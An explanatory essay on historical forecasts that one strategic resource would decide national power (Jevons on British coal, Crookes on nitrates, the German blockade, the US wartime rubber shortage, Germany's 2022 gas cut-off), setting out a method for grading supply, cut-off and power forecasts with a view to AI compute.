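# Forecasts about which strategic resource would determine national power, and what their record implies for compute and AI

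## What do forecasts about strategic resources claim, and how can they be graded?

A strategic resource is an input that states treat as essential to economic or military power and that rivals could withhold. Since the 1860s, analysts and governments have treated coal, nitrates, rubber, oil, uranium, steel, memory chips, rare earths and data as strategic resources, and have forecast that one or another would decide which countries were strong. The newest candidate is compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Some of the old forecasts came true and many did not, and people now cite both kinds when they argue about chips. Most of the famous forecasts contain more than one claim, so it helps to grade each claim separately.

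### Three claims that travel together

A supply forecast is a claim that a resource will become scarce, or that its output will peak by some date. A cut-off forecast is a claim that a country denied the resource will be crippled or forced to give way. A power forecast is a claim that whoever holds most of the resource will be the strongest country.

Suppose that in 1920 an analyst studies tarnium, a made-up metal that every good engine needs. Arland mines 70 percent of it. The analyst forecasts that world output will peak by 1940, that neighbouring Borland would have to give way within a year if Arland stopped shipments, and that Arland will be the strongest country by 1950. In 1932 Arland stops shipments. Borland's factories run out in eight months, and Borland gives up a disputed province. Prospectors then find the metal on two other continents, and output in 1940 is three times its 1920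 level. By 1950 the strongest country is Corland, which mines no tarnium but buys it on the open market and builds the best engines. The analyst's forecast about the cut-off was right, but the forecasts about supply and national power were wrong.

If one claim comes true, it can even make another less likely to. If output had started to fall in 1925, Borland's engineers would have had seven years' warning to move to another alloy, and the stoppage of 1932 might have been only a nuisance.

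Each claim also needs different evidence. A supply forecast depends on geology, prices and mining methods, while a cut-off forecast depends on what the target can do without, and how soon. A power forecast needs much more. Proving that a metal is running out does little to support one, because the forecaster also has to show that this one input outweighs factories, skills, population and everything else that makes a country strong.

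### Reserves

Supply forecasts usually start from reserves, the part of a deposit that is known and worth extracting at today's prices and with today's methods. In USGS (2026), its yearly summary of mineral statistics, the US Geological Survey suggests thinking of reserves as a "working inventory" of the mining companies. Drilling costs money, so companies explore only about as far ahead as their business needs. Dividing reserves by yearly consumption therefore mostly measures how far ahead companies have explored, rather than how many years of supply are left.

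The agency uses copper as its example. Estimates in 1970 put world copper reserves at about 280 million tons. Miners have since dug up about 712 million tons, and reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million. The copper mined since 1970 plus 2024 reserves already slightly exceeds the 1.6 billion tons that 1970 estimates gave for all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits.

One metal's record can't be generalized to the others. Reserves can shrink as well as grow, when miners use up the ore or extraction becomes unprofitable. The figures are also less certain than they look, because the agency doesn't measure reserves itself and carries some national estimates forward for years when it receives no new information.

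### Substitution, efficiency and time

Substitution means replacing a scarce input with another material, process or source. An efficiency gain means getting the same result from less of the input. Germany had to do both quickly in 2022, when Russia, which had supplied 55 percent of its gas, cut deliveries in June and stopped its main pipeline at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) describe how Germans responded. Importers changed source by buying American liquefied gas through Dutch terminals, and a glassmaker changed material by switching its furnaces from gas to fuel oil. Manufacturers could also import gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of using gas to make them. Between July 2022 and March 2023, gas use fell by about 20 percent overall and by 26 percent in industry. Not all of that was efficiency, because a household that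 turns down its thermostat also gets less heat, and output in chemicals, glass and similar industries fell by up to a fifth.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else a factory uses. With an elasticity of 0.5, the factory will use about 5 percent less gas relative to its other inputs. With an elasticity of zero, it will use its inputs in the same proportions whatever the price. People who forecast collapse after a supply cut-off usually assume an elasticity close to zero, often without saying so. Moll and colleagues show with a calculation for Germany that the size of the forecast loss is extremely sensitive to this assumption.

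The people closest to production tend to underestimate the elasticity of substitution. An engineer may be right that a particular furnace cannot run without gas, but the country can import glass or customers can switch to plastic, so the elasticity is larger for a whole economy than for one plant. Moll and colleagues also mention another explanation, that industry executives have an interest in sounding alarmed.

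How much time people have to adjust matters at least as much. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, which holds that elasticity is larger over longer periods, for producers as well as users. The 2026 war in Iran was an unusually clear test of how producers respond in the first few months. After the US and Israeli attack of 28 February, the closing of the Strait of Hormuz took about 15 percent of the world's oil off the market, and the price of the main American crude rose from an average of $61 a barrel to a peak of $115. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) finds that American shale producers, supposedly the quickest to respond, raised output in March by only about 0.02 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. The response was much the same over the first quarter after the outbreak. Earlier studies had put the figure at about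 0.6, which would have meant 26 percent more shale oil within a month.

A country's dependence on a foreign supplier can change greatly within a year. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, writes that the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and that shops ran out when Beijing curbed exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A typical rare-earth mine, by contrast, takes nine years to reach production. Over several decades, people can find new deposits and develop new materials and designs, and the copper figures show how much can change.

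People can easily misunderstand one another about supply cut-offs if they have different time periods in mind. A forecast that a country cannot manage without some input may be wrong over ten years but right over six months, which is long enough to lose a war. Stockpiles matter because they give a country time to find substitutes.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few producers that one of them can stop it. Fishman, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sets three tests: one country or a coalition of close allies must hold a dominant share, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the holder must be able to inflict much more pain than it suffers. Masks fail the second test because buyers can find substitutes. American tariffs on Canada fail the third because American refineries and power grids run partly on Canadian energy.

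Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country's power rises disproportionately as it nears full control of a market. A supplier with 95 percent of a market can more or less dictate terms, but one with 85 percent has much less leverage because buyers can go elsewhere. On their account, a rival provider with even a tenth of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure, and most industries are not strategic at all.

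That is slightly at odds with Fishman's own list of chokepoints, which includes AI chips because the American firm Nvidia sells more than 85 percent of them. The two are consistent if the remaining sellers are also American or allied, since the share held by the US and its allies is then higher than Nvidia's. But a market share is of little use without knowing whose share it is and whether the other suppliers would sell to the target.

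### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Substitution and chokepoints explain why a cut-off might hurt. They don't cover every reason for a government to care about a technology. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a broader test in the form of a product:

Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding. Here, it leads firms or individual branches of the military, left to themselves, to invest too little in the asset or do too little to secure its supply. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, rather than spreading across borders. The term does not refer to state ownership.

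Ding and Dafoe multiply importance, externality and nationalization because an asset needs all three to be strategic. Infantry platoons depend on machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so the externality is close to zero and so is the product. Basic science is important, and private firms underinvest in it, but rivals can read the published results, so nationalization is close to zero.

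The externality can arise in three ways, which Ding and Dafoe call strategic logics. In the cumulative logic, early leaders build up advantages that keep others out. Their example is aircraft engines, where research is so expensive and learning so slow that Chinese firms still lag behind the top producers despite state support. In the infrastructure logic, an asset raises productivity across the whole country but its builders capture only part of the gain, as with American railroads between 1850 and 1890. In the dependency logic, supply is concentrated and substitutes are few, so an enemy can cut the asset off, as the British blockade in the First World War cut off Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, the raw material for explosives. Oil fits all three logics, which partly explains why people have made so many forecasts about it.

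Official definitions tend to cover less ground. Under the US Energy Act of 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Mineral Resources* sets out, a critical mineral is one that is essential to economic and national security, has a vulnerable supply chain and serves an essential function in manufacturing. That amounts to importance plus dependency, and it leaves out the other two logics. (It also excludes fuels, so oil can never make the list.)

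Cut-off forecasts generally rest on the dependency logic. Power forecasts more often rest on the cumulative logic, that a lead will reinforce itself, or the infrastructure logic, that it will improve everything else a country does. A resource can therefore be of little use for coercing other countries and still add a lot to national power, or the reverse.

The formula has no units, and Ding and Dafoe present it as a diagnostic tool, which they illustrate with American policy towards Japan in the 1980s and 1990s but do not claim to have proved. An asset's strategic level also changes over time. Ding and Dafoe attach dates to nearly all their examples, and they judge that steel had lost its strategic standing by the 1990s and that uranium ore turned out to be too widespread to give anyone lasting control. A forecaster who is right that a resource is strategic today may still be wrong about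 how long it will stay that way.

### The grading rule

Old forecasts are hard to grade. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tried to work out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and learned little. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that many were too vague to grade. For example, a forecaster in 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can now say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. For other forecasts, the data needed to check them no longer exist. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was seldom a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult. Muehlhauser also complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient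 and pessimists listing failures.

That last complaint applies to any history of resource forecasts. The well-known ones are well known because they caused alarm, or because they failed or succeeded dramatically, so a percentage of hits among them would mean very little. What one can do is treat each case in the same way, and the rule for every case from coal to compute is to establish:

- who forecast what, when, and for what date
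- what happened
- what people did because of the forecast.

German gas illustrates the rule. On 7 March 2022 Moll and Schularick, with several co-authors, forecast that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year, compared with a year in which the gas kept flowing. Two other studies, one paid for by the trade unions and one by a business association, put the loss at 12 percent. Fearing a collapse, the German government kept buying Russian gas and filling storage sites until Russia stopped selling that summer. Output grew by nearly 2 percent over 2022, but shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

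Even this well-documented case has two difficulties that recur with older forecasts. The first is that the forecasts were conditional. They compared Germany without Russian gas to Germany with it, and nobody can observe what would have happened with the gas. Growth of 2 percent does not refute a forecast loss of 3 percent, because growth might otherwise have been 5. The figures can still rule out the extremes. As Moll and colleagues point out, a true loss of 12 percent would mean that Germany had been about to grow by around 12 percent, which nobody believes. They are assessing their own forecasts, and GDP makes the damage look smaller than real wages do, since wages fell much more sharply. Still, the 12 percent forecasts look clearly wrong, while the data can't really distinguish a loss of 1 percent from a loss of 3.

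Older forecasts often carry a condition such as "if growth continues". If growth then stops, the forecast is, strictly speaking, untested. But where the author also urged a policy, it seems fair to grade the condition as well, because the advice only made sense if the author thought the condition was likely.

The other difficulty is that people react to forecasts. If an economist predicts a glut of wheat and farmers respond by planting something else, the glut never comes. Sociologists call this a suicidal prophecy. The German pessimists' warnings may have prompted the country to stockpile gas from April to August, but calculations by Moll and colleagues suggest that this added a margin of safety rather than averting a disaster. Storage sites were about 65 percent full when the heating season ended, and without the Russian gas from those months they would still have been about 25 percent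 full, assuming the same consumption.

The check matters because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. To support that claim, the forecaster needs evidence that the people who acted had the forecast in mind, that they acted in time, and that their actions were large enough to explain the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

Countries often react to the threat of a cut-off without any published forecast, because one earlier cut-off is enough to warn them. Clayton and colleagues describe how Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the Western sanctions of 2014, which helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Someone who had forecast in 2013 that such sanctions would cripple Russia might have been right about 2013 and wrong about 2022, so a forecast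 about a cut-off needs a date, like any other forecast.

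## Did dearer coal end Britain's power?

The best-known early forecast of this kind was about British coal, and it included dates. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep growing on its own coal. *The Anxiety of Abundance* (Madureira, 2012) describes how the book reached Parliament and set off a national argument about decline.

Jevons's argument starts from the claim that Britain owed its lead to cheap coal. By his account, the English learned most of their industrial skills from abroad until about 1750. German miners brought over their equipment, and Dutch engineers drained the fens. Coal then gave Britain cheap iron. It also gave Britain steam engines, which inventors first built to pump water out of mines, and railways, which began as tracks for coal wagons. By 1860 British pits produced about 80 million of the world's 130 million tons of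 coal.

British coal output was growing by about 3.5 percent a year, and miners had taken the shallow coal first, so growth would drive them deeper. Jevons estimated that manufacturers would pay nearly double for fuel once the average pit was 2,000 feet deep, and that at 3,000 or 4,000 feet the cost would block further progress. He argued that imports wouldn't help, because coal is so heavy for its value that freight from America would leave British manufacturers paying three or four times the 1865 price. He therefore expected industry to move to wherever coal was cheapest, above all to the United States, whose coalfields covered about 36 times the area of Britain's.

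Jevons forecast that Britain's growth would have to stop, that the check on growth would be noticeable within a century, and that the country would lose its manufacturing and maritime supremacy along with its growth. The forecast did not depend on the mines running empty. In the preface to the second edition, he called them "literally inexhaustible", meaning that there would always be coal at some price.

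### The compounding

A quantity that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles about every 20 years and is about 31 times larger after a century. Jevons started from 83.6 million tons in 1861:

83.6 × 1.035^10 = 117.9 million tons in 1871

83.6 × 1.035^100 = 2,607.5 million tons in 1961

The yearly amounts from 1861 to 1970 add up to nearly 103 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had only about 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface.

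How long that coal would last depended almost entirely on how fast output grew. As Madureira recounts, Hull's survey implied 1,100 years of supply at the rate of use of the late 1850s. In 1863 the industrialist William Armstrong assumed that output would rise by a fixed 2.75 million tons a year, and got 212 years from the same coal. If output grew by a fixed percentage each year instead, the coal would last little more than 100 years. On Jevons's assumptions, finding half as much coal again would have extended the supply by only about 12 years.

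For 1871 the extrapolation was almost exact. Officials recorded 117.35 million tons, and in December 1872 The Spectator, a London weekly, called this a curious illustration of "the power of scientific prediction". The match was partly luck, because officials had since revised the 1861 figure up to 85.6 million tons, which put actual growth at about 3.2 percent a year. The extrapolation was much less accurate for later years. The table extends both assumptions, starting Armstrong's from the 1863 output of 86.3 million tons.

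| Year | 3.5 percent a year (Jevons), million tons | 2.75 million tons a year (Armstrong), million tons | Recorded output, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 108 | 117 |
| 1903 | 355 | 196 | 230 |
| 1913 | 500 | 224 | 287 |

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million metric tonnes. In 1961, when the extrapolation reached 2.6 billion tons, British pits produced less than they had in 1913.

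Critics and the two royal commissions on coal supplies, appointed in 1866 and 1901, treated Jevons's large figures for future coal consumption as a failed forecast. The economist A. W. Flux, who edited the third edition in 1906, objected in its preface that they had misread the book, because Jevons had calculated the figures to show that such growth could not last. The text supports Flux, since Jevons concluded from the table that "we can never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed".

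Few of his critics noticed his looser guess that, if growth stopped within half a century, coal output would by then probably be three or four times as high. Output peaked in 1913, fifty years after the last figures in his main series, at 3.3 times the level in those figures.

This is only a partial defence. Almost nothing can grow by a fixed percentage for ever, so a forecaster deserves little credit for saying that coal output couldn't. It was harder to predict why growth would stop and how that would affect Britain.

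### Efficiency and the Jevons effect

Jevons argued in 1865 that using fuel more efficiently increases total consumption, which economists now call the Jevons effect. He was answering the objection that better engines would need less coal.

Suppose a district has 100 steam engines that each burn 10 tons of coal a week, 1,000 tons in all. Then an engineer designs one that does the same work on 5 tons. If the district replaces all 100 engines and adds no more, it will burn 500 tons. But steam power is now cheaper, so mill owners who had relied on horses or water wheels buy engines too. With 150 engines the district burns 750 tons, and half of the expected saving is lost, which economists call a rebound of 50 percent. With 250 engines it burns 1,250 tons, more than before the invention. This is the Jevons effect, a rebound of more than 100 percent, and in this example it happens only if the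 number of engines more than doubles.

Jevons thought that using coal more efficiently normally increased total consumption. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use had risen tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron. In contrast, Thomas Savery's steam engine, from the end of the seventeenth century, was too inefficient to be widely used. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high".

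These examples come from a time when steam and iron were still spreading into new uses, and later evidence is more mixed. British iron and steel makers burned 32 million tons of coal in 1869 and only 28 million in 1903, according to the figures that Flux added to *The Coal Question*. His answer was that the world's output of pig iron had quadrupled in the meantime and that the coal used to make iron and steel had probably doubled, although the extra demand had not fallen on British mines. For the years between the wars, Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011), an article on an energy and environment website, cites the economist H. W. Singer. Singer calculated that by 1935 savings since 1924 had left British industry using 28 percent less coal than it otherwise would have, and total coal use did not grow even though the economy did. The rebound seems to be large while a technology is spreading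 and smaller once most people who want it have it. (The same question arises when people apply the Jevons effect to AI chips.)

Jevons's second reply was that foreigners could buy efficient engines too, so Britain's position relative to them would hardly improve. This argument does not depend on the size of the rebound, and it is mostly right, but efficient engines also make cheap coal less of an advantage, even when everyone has them. If British coal costs 5 shillings a ton more than American coal, an engine that burns 10 tons a week costs 50 shillings a week more to run in Britain. With an engine that burns 5 tons, the gap is only 25 shillings.

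### Substitutes

Jevons considered the alternatives to coal and rejected them all. One large Welsh ironworks would have needed 1,000 windmills, which would have stood idle in calm weather. Water power would have required factories to move to rivers. He dismissed popular hopes for electricity because it was a way to distribute power, which still had to come from another source.

Jevons was badly wrong about petroleum. In the passage that Resilience reproduces, he accepts that oil is better than coal for many purposes, but describes it as the "essence of coal", with a natural supply much smaller and less certain than coal's. Oil already cost about £15 a ton, nearly 40 times the 8 shillings that steam coal cost at Newcastle in 1860. He thought the only way to get much more of it was to distil it from coal, which would use up the mines faster. In 1865 people burned oil mainly in lamps. His judgement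 was reasonable for the next ten years, but he was forecasting for a century. Madureira points out that Armstrong, writing two years earlier, had taken solar energy and hydroelectricity more seriously.

### The supply forecast

British coal did become about 50 percent dearer relative to other goods between the late 1860s and the late 1890s. Flux's tables in *The Coal Question* show that its export price was almost unchanged, while prices in general fell by more than a third. Part of the reason was the one Jevons gave, that miners were working deeper and thinner seams. Resilience reports that output per hour of work fell from about 0.14 to 0.11 tons between 1865 and 1913. Mine owners were also slow to modernise, and in 1913 machines cut only 8.5 percent of British coal. Total output kept rising because the workforce grew from 315,000 to 1.13 million.

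British coal declined after 1913 for several reasons that are hard to separate. The army took miners during the First World War, German mines became more productive than British ones, and Germany delivered free coal to France and Italy as war reparations. Customers also needed less coal because they used it more efficiently or, like the Royal Navy, switched to oil. Madureira blames competition from other sources of energy and rules out depletion. A 1913 world survey put Britain's coal at 161.5 billion tons, a generous estimate that included coal thought merely possible, and British mines produced less than 9 percent of that from 1914 to 2008. By 2008 proved reserves were only 0.13 billion tons, because the rest was no longer profitable to mine.

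Jevons's supply forecast was right that growth would stop within a century and that mining would cost more, but only half right about the mechanism. He expected buyers to pay ever more for British coal because they had no alternative, but many of them found one.

It is implausible that the warning changed the outcome. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, used it to argue for paying off the national debt while the coal lasted, but by 1906 the debt was almost back to its 1865 level. The first royal commission, which included mine owners hostile to the idea of scarcity, reported in 1871. Madureira explains that it reached a reassuring estimate of 360 years of supply by adding 56 billion tons of undiscovered coal to the 90 billion already proven and by assuming slower growth. It was right about the slower growth. Coal prices were soaring when the report came out, so Parliament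 promptly set up another inquiry, and the alarm faded only when prices fell in the 1880s.

### The cut-off and power forecasts

Jevons claimed that a leading industrial country could not run on imported fuel. This was the closest he came to forecasting that a rival would cut off supply, since Britain mined its own coal. He quoted a French official report of 1859 which held that no major coal-using industry could arise in France on English coal. By the early 1900s, according to Flux's figures in *The Coal Question*, France was importing about 14 million tons of coal a year and mining 34 million. Britain later imported oil on a large scale and stayed prosperous, but it lost its place as the leading industrial country, which was the loss Jevons had chiefly warned about.

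The power forecast looks better at first. Jevons predicted that other countries would overtake Britain in coal output, and the United States did so in 1899. By 1903 it was mining 319 million tons to Britain's 230 million, and Britain's share of world output had fallen from 60 to 27 percent. American industry also overtook British industry.

The rising price of British coal probably explains only a little of why the United States overtook Britain. At the time, British coal output was still growing by about 2 percent a year and Britain was exporting nearly a fifth of it, so its factories were probably not short of fuel. American soft coal was cheaper at the mine, and the price gap had been widening, so coal surely helped American industry. But the United States had nearly twice Britain's population by 1900, and would probably have overtaken it even if British coal had stayed as cheap as in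 1865.

Germany is a harder case for Jevons, who had not seen it as a serious rival. Its industry grew so fast that Flux called the development of its coalfields the most important change since the book first appeared. Yet German coal cost about as much at the pit as British coal, and its price had not fallen relative to Britain's. Germany needed plenty of coal to industrialise, but not cheaper coal than Britain's. Large coalfields were not enough either. A 1901 estimate gave China a larger area of them than any other country, but China was not an industrial power. Jevons had allowed for this by saying that manufacturing would move to cheap coal especially when it was in the hands of people "as energetic and ingenious as ourselves". That condition makes the forecast more plausible, but also makes it depend heavily on skill.

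Madureira notes that economic historians have since questioned how closely Britain's industrial lead depended on coal, a link both sides of the Victorian debate took for granted.

Jevons thought that even if someone found a substitute for coal, it would not preserve Britain's lead, because Britain's special advantage was in coal and other sources of power were open to everyone. This argument has held up better than his remarks on petroleum. When oil replaced coal, it kept British ships and factories running. But it came mostly from abroad until the discoveries off Scotland in the 1970s, and it gave Britain no advantage over its rivals like the one coal had given it in 1860.

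## Did losing nitrates or rubber cripple a country at war?

Jevons worried that coal would grow more expensive over decades, which would give buyers time to find alternatives, but a war can cut off a resource within weeks. Germany lost access to Chilean nitrates in 1914, and the United States lost nearly all its rubber supply in 1942. Both kept fighting, mainly because chemists could make substitutes, though the United States came closer to running out than the usual accounts of a wartime miracle suggest.

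### Crookes and the nitrate beds

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use it from the air until it has been fixed, meaning combined with other elements. Nitrates are one form of fixed nitrogen, and they are also needed to make explosives. In the 1890s the only large source of nitrates was a strip of desert in northern Chile.

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes said that the world's bread would soon depend on Chile's nitrate desert. He recalled Jevons's warning about the exhaustion of British coal and argued that running out of fixed nitrogen would be far worse.

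By his count, 516 million people ate wheat bread, and the number was growing by about six million a year. Farmers could add only about 100 million acres to the 163 million they already sowed, which would feed the extra mouths until 1931. The alternative was to raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. In a long-running English field experiment each extra bushel had taken 22.86 pounds of nitrate, so the world would need:

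163 million acres × 7.3 bushels × 22.86 pounds = 27.2 billion pounds, or about 12 million tons a year

Chile was exporting about 1.2 million tons of nitrate a year. Cautious local authorities expected the rich ore to last 20 to 30 years at roughly that rate, and Crookes thought the supply might last perhaps 50 years if the poorer ore proved usable. He said the beds would last no more than four years if they were mined at the rate needed for wheat.

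Crookes expected someone to solve the problem by learning to fix nitrogen from the air cheaply. About seven tons of the gas press down on every square yard of ground. "It is the chemist who must come to the rescue," he said. The speech caused a sensation, but John Lawes and Henry Gilbert, who had run the field experiment he relied on, did not share his anxiety.

In 1931, when Crookes had expected wheat to run short, farmers instead faced a glut and ruinous prices. Synthetic fertiliser contributed little to the surplus, because the prairie farmers who grew much of it used hardly any. Crookes seems to have underestimated how much land people could plough. He was right that chemists would learn to fix nitrogen, and they did so before the First World War cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate.

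### The blockade of Germany

When war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chile. According to Ding and Dafoe, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, and they judge that losing access to it severely hampered Germany's supply of explosives.

Germany already had most of a solution. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, by forcing the two gases over a catalyst at high pressure. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913, less than a year before the war. But explosives need nitric acid, and BASF could not make it from ammonia on a large scale until 1915. Until then Germany relied on stocks, including nitrate its army seized in Belgium, and on ammonia from coke ovens.

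The first winter was therefore the most dangerous time for Germany. If the war had begun in 1910, Haber's process would have existed only in the laboratory, and the blockade might well have forced Germany to stop fighting much sooner. Instead, Germany fought for more than four years, and BASF opened a second large plant, at Leuna, in 1917. Farmers got less nitrogen because the army had first call on it.

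### The rubber alarm of the 1920s

Americans worried about their rubber supply long before they lost it. In 1914 Britain stopped rubber exports from its Asian colonies to the United States for two weeks, until the Americans agreed not to resell to Germany. In the 1920s the British restricted exports under the Stevenson plan to push up the price. Rubber was then the largest American commodity import, and *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) describes a rush to find other sources. Harvey Firestone planted rubber trees in Liberia, with some success. Henry Ford cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon, where leaf blight killed the trees. Thomas Edison spent the last four years of his life testing other plants that might yield rubber.

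The Stevenson plan broke down in 1928. When the price of rubber collapsed in the Depression, most of the interest in alternatives disappeared, though the United States still depended on the same distant plantations.

Dwight Eisenhower, then a little-known army major, was one of the few who kept worrying. In 1930 the army sent him to inspect plantings of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. He forecast that if war cut the sea routes to South-East Asia, "shortage of rubber in the United States would rapidly become acute". He proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule, enough for about 71,400 tons of rubber a year. His superiors did nothing, and his forecast proved accurate twelve years later.

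### The stockpile

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon held nearly all the plantations of South-East Asia, which had supplied 97 percent of American rubber. The American stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). That was about ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use, and just over half of the government's June 1941 target of 1.2 million long tons.

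Field blames Jesse Jones, a Texan banker who controlled the government's main lending agency. Jones did not want to overpay, so his buyers would offer no more than 18.5 cents a pound. After a fire destroyed 15,000 tons in a government warehouse in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured. He later explained that higher bids would have led growers to hold back their rubber for still higher prices. Field finds this unconvincing because the growers had ample spare capacity and feared that the Americans would build synthetic rubber plants.

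Field calculates that Jones's thrift cost more than it saved. Buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace the whole wartime output of synthetic rubber, about 1.34 million tons, would have cost about $780 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost nearly $2.2 billion, about as much as the atomic bomb. The comparison somewhat favors the stockpile because it assumes that the United States could have bought more than a year's worth of extra imports without raising the price, and it leaves out the value of the industry the plants became after the war. But even if the price had doubled, the stockpile would have cost about $1.4 billion.

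### The Baruch committee's warning

In August 1942 President Roosevelt asked three men to find out how bad the shortage was: the financier Bernard Baruch, James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their forecast, covering the eighteen months to January 1944, was simple arithmetic:

578,000 tons in stock + 53,000 tons of expected imports = 631,000 tons

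842,000 tons of essential needs − 631,000 tons = a shortfall of 211,000 tons

In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) warned of "both a military and a civilian collapse". Without new supplies, military and export needs alone would use up the rubber stock before the end of the following summer. The essential needs did not include new tyres for passenger cars.

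The committee wanted more synthetic rubber plants, under a single administrator, and it wanted to save the rubber already on the roads. Tyres on American vehicles held about a million tons, more than the government's whole stockpile, and car tyres were wearing out eight times as fast as they were being replaced. The committee recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which would make tyres last nearly 40 percent longer, and a cut in average driving from 6,700 miles a year to 5,000. To enforce the cut, it proposed rationing petrol nationwide, although there was no national shortage of petrol. Roosevelt began nationwide rationing on 1 December, and quoted the committee's warning in his *Letter to the Rubber Director and the Price Administrator* (1942).

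### Building a rubber industry

The U.S. government chose a rubber that the Germans called Buna S and the Americans renamed GR-S, for "government rubber, styrene". Factories made it from about three parts butadiene, a gas, and one part styrene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but nobody in the United States was making enough butadiene.

The chemistry of synthetic rubber was decades old by the Second World War, as Solo (1959) explains in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate. Before the First World War the Russian government, fearing a blockade, offered a prize for a practical substitute for natural rubber, and the chemist Lebedev developed a cheap way to make butadiene. The Russians later made butadiene from grain, and the Germans from coal. Standard Oil of New Jersey shared research with the German chemical company I. G. Farben, and when the two separated in September 1939,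 Standard kept the American rights to their joint patents. Soviet factories had been making synthetic rubber for over ten years when the Soviet government offered to exchange information in February 1942, but American officials did not take up the offer.

Standard first raised synthetic rubber with the military in January 1939. A plan for an industry existed by November 1940, but Jones cancelled it in February 1941, arguing that the stockpile would last three years. He later agreed to pay for four small demonstration plants, but not for the butadiene they needed. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

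After that the government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. It hired private companies to run them, and these included the four big tyre makers, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and United States Rubber. The programme made its first rubber in May 1942. At Institute, West Virginia, workers began building the rubber units in August 1942, and the first shipment left on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The table compares GR-S output, as reported by the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website, with Field's figures for total American use.

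| Year | GR-S output, long tons | American use of natural and synthetic rubber, long tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0 | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 4,000 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,000 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,000 | 711,000 |

In 1945 GR-S output reached 756,000 tons, nearly as much as all the rubber the country had used in 1941.

Being able to make butadiene from either petroleum or alcohol mattered a great deal. The oil companies had designed the programme around petroleum, which was expected to be cheaper in the long run, but the petroleum plants were complicated, and the three largest did not start production until 1944. The alcohol plants were simpler, and the Depression had left huge grain surpluses to make the alcohol from. The three largest alcohol plants all opened in 1943 and ran well above their planned capacity. Of the 425,000 tons of butadiene made by the end of June 1944, 321,000 came from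 alcohol. Field doubts that the petroleum plants were needed to win the war.

Attempts to find more natural rubber mostly failed. Officials expected 60,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but got 26,200 and 32,800. Three weeks after the fall of Singapore, Congress voted $45 million to grow guayule, a rubber-producing shrub. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much rubber. If the government had planted guayule in the 1930s, as Eisenhower proposed, it would have been ready for the war.

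### Did the warning come true?

The committee had counted on 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943, and warned that the country's supplies would run out if it produced only 200,000. Actual output was 182,000 tons, yet about 140,000 tons of natural rubber were still in stock at the end of the year.

The country got through 1943 largely by using less rubber. Before the war, tyres for passenger cars had taken about 250,000 tons of crude rubber a year, and the committee's plan for 1943 allowed them 3,000. That cut probably saved more rubber that year than the new plants produced. The army had also cut its crude rubber requirements by about 45 percent.

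The warning clearly helped bring about nationwide rationing, since Roosevelt cited it, but it deserves much less credit for the plants. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, on the official opening of the plant at Institute, reported that the 250,000 tons of yearly capacity about to come into use all dated from before the Baruch report.

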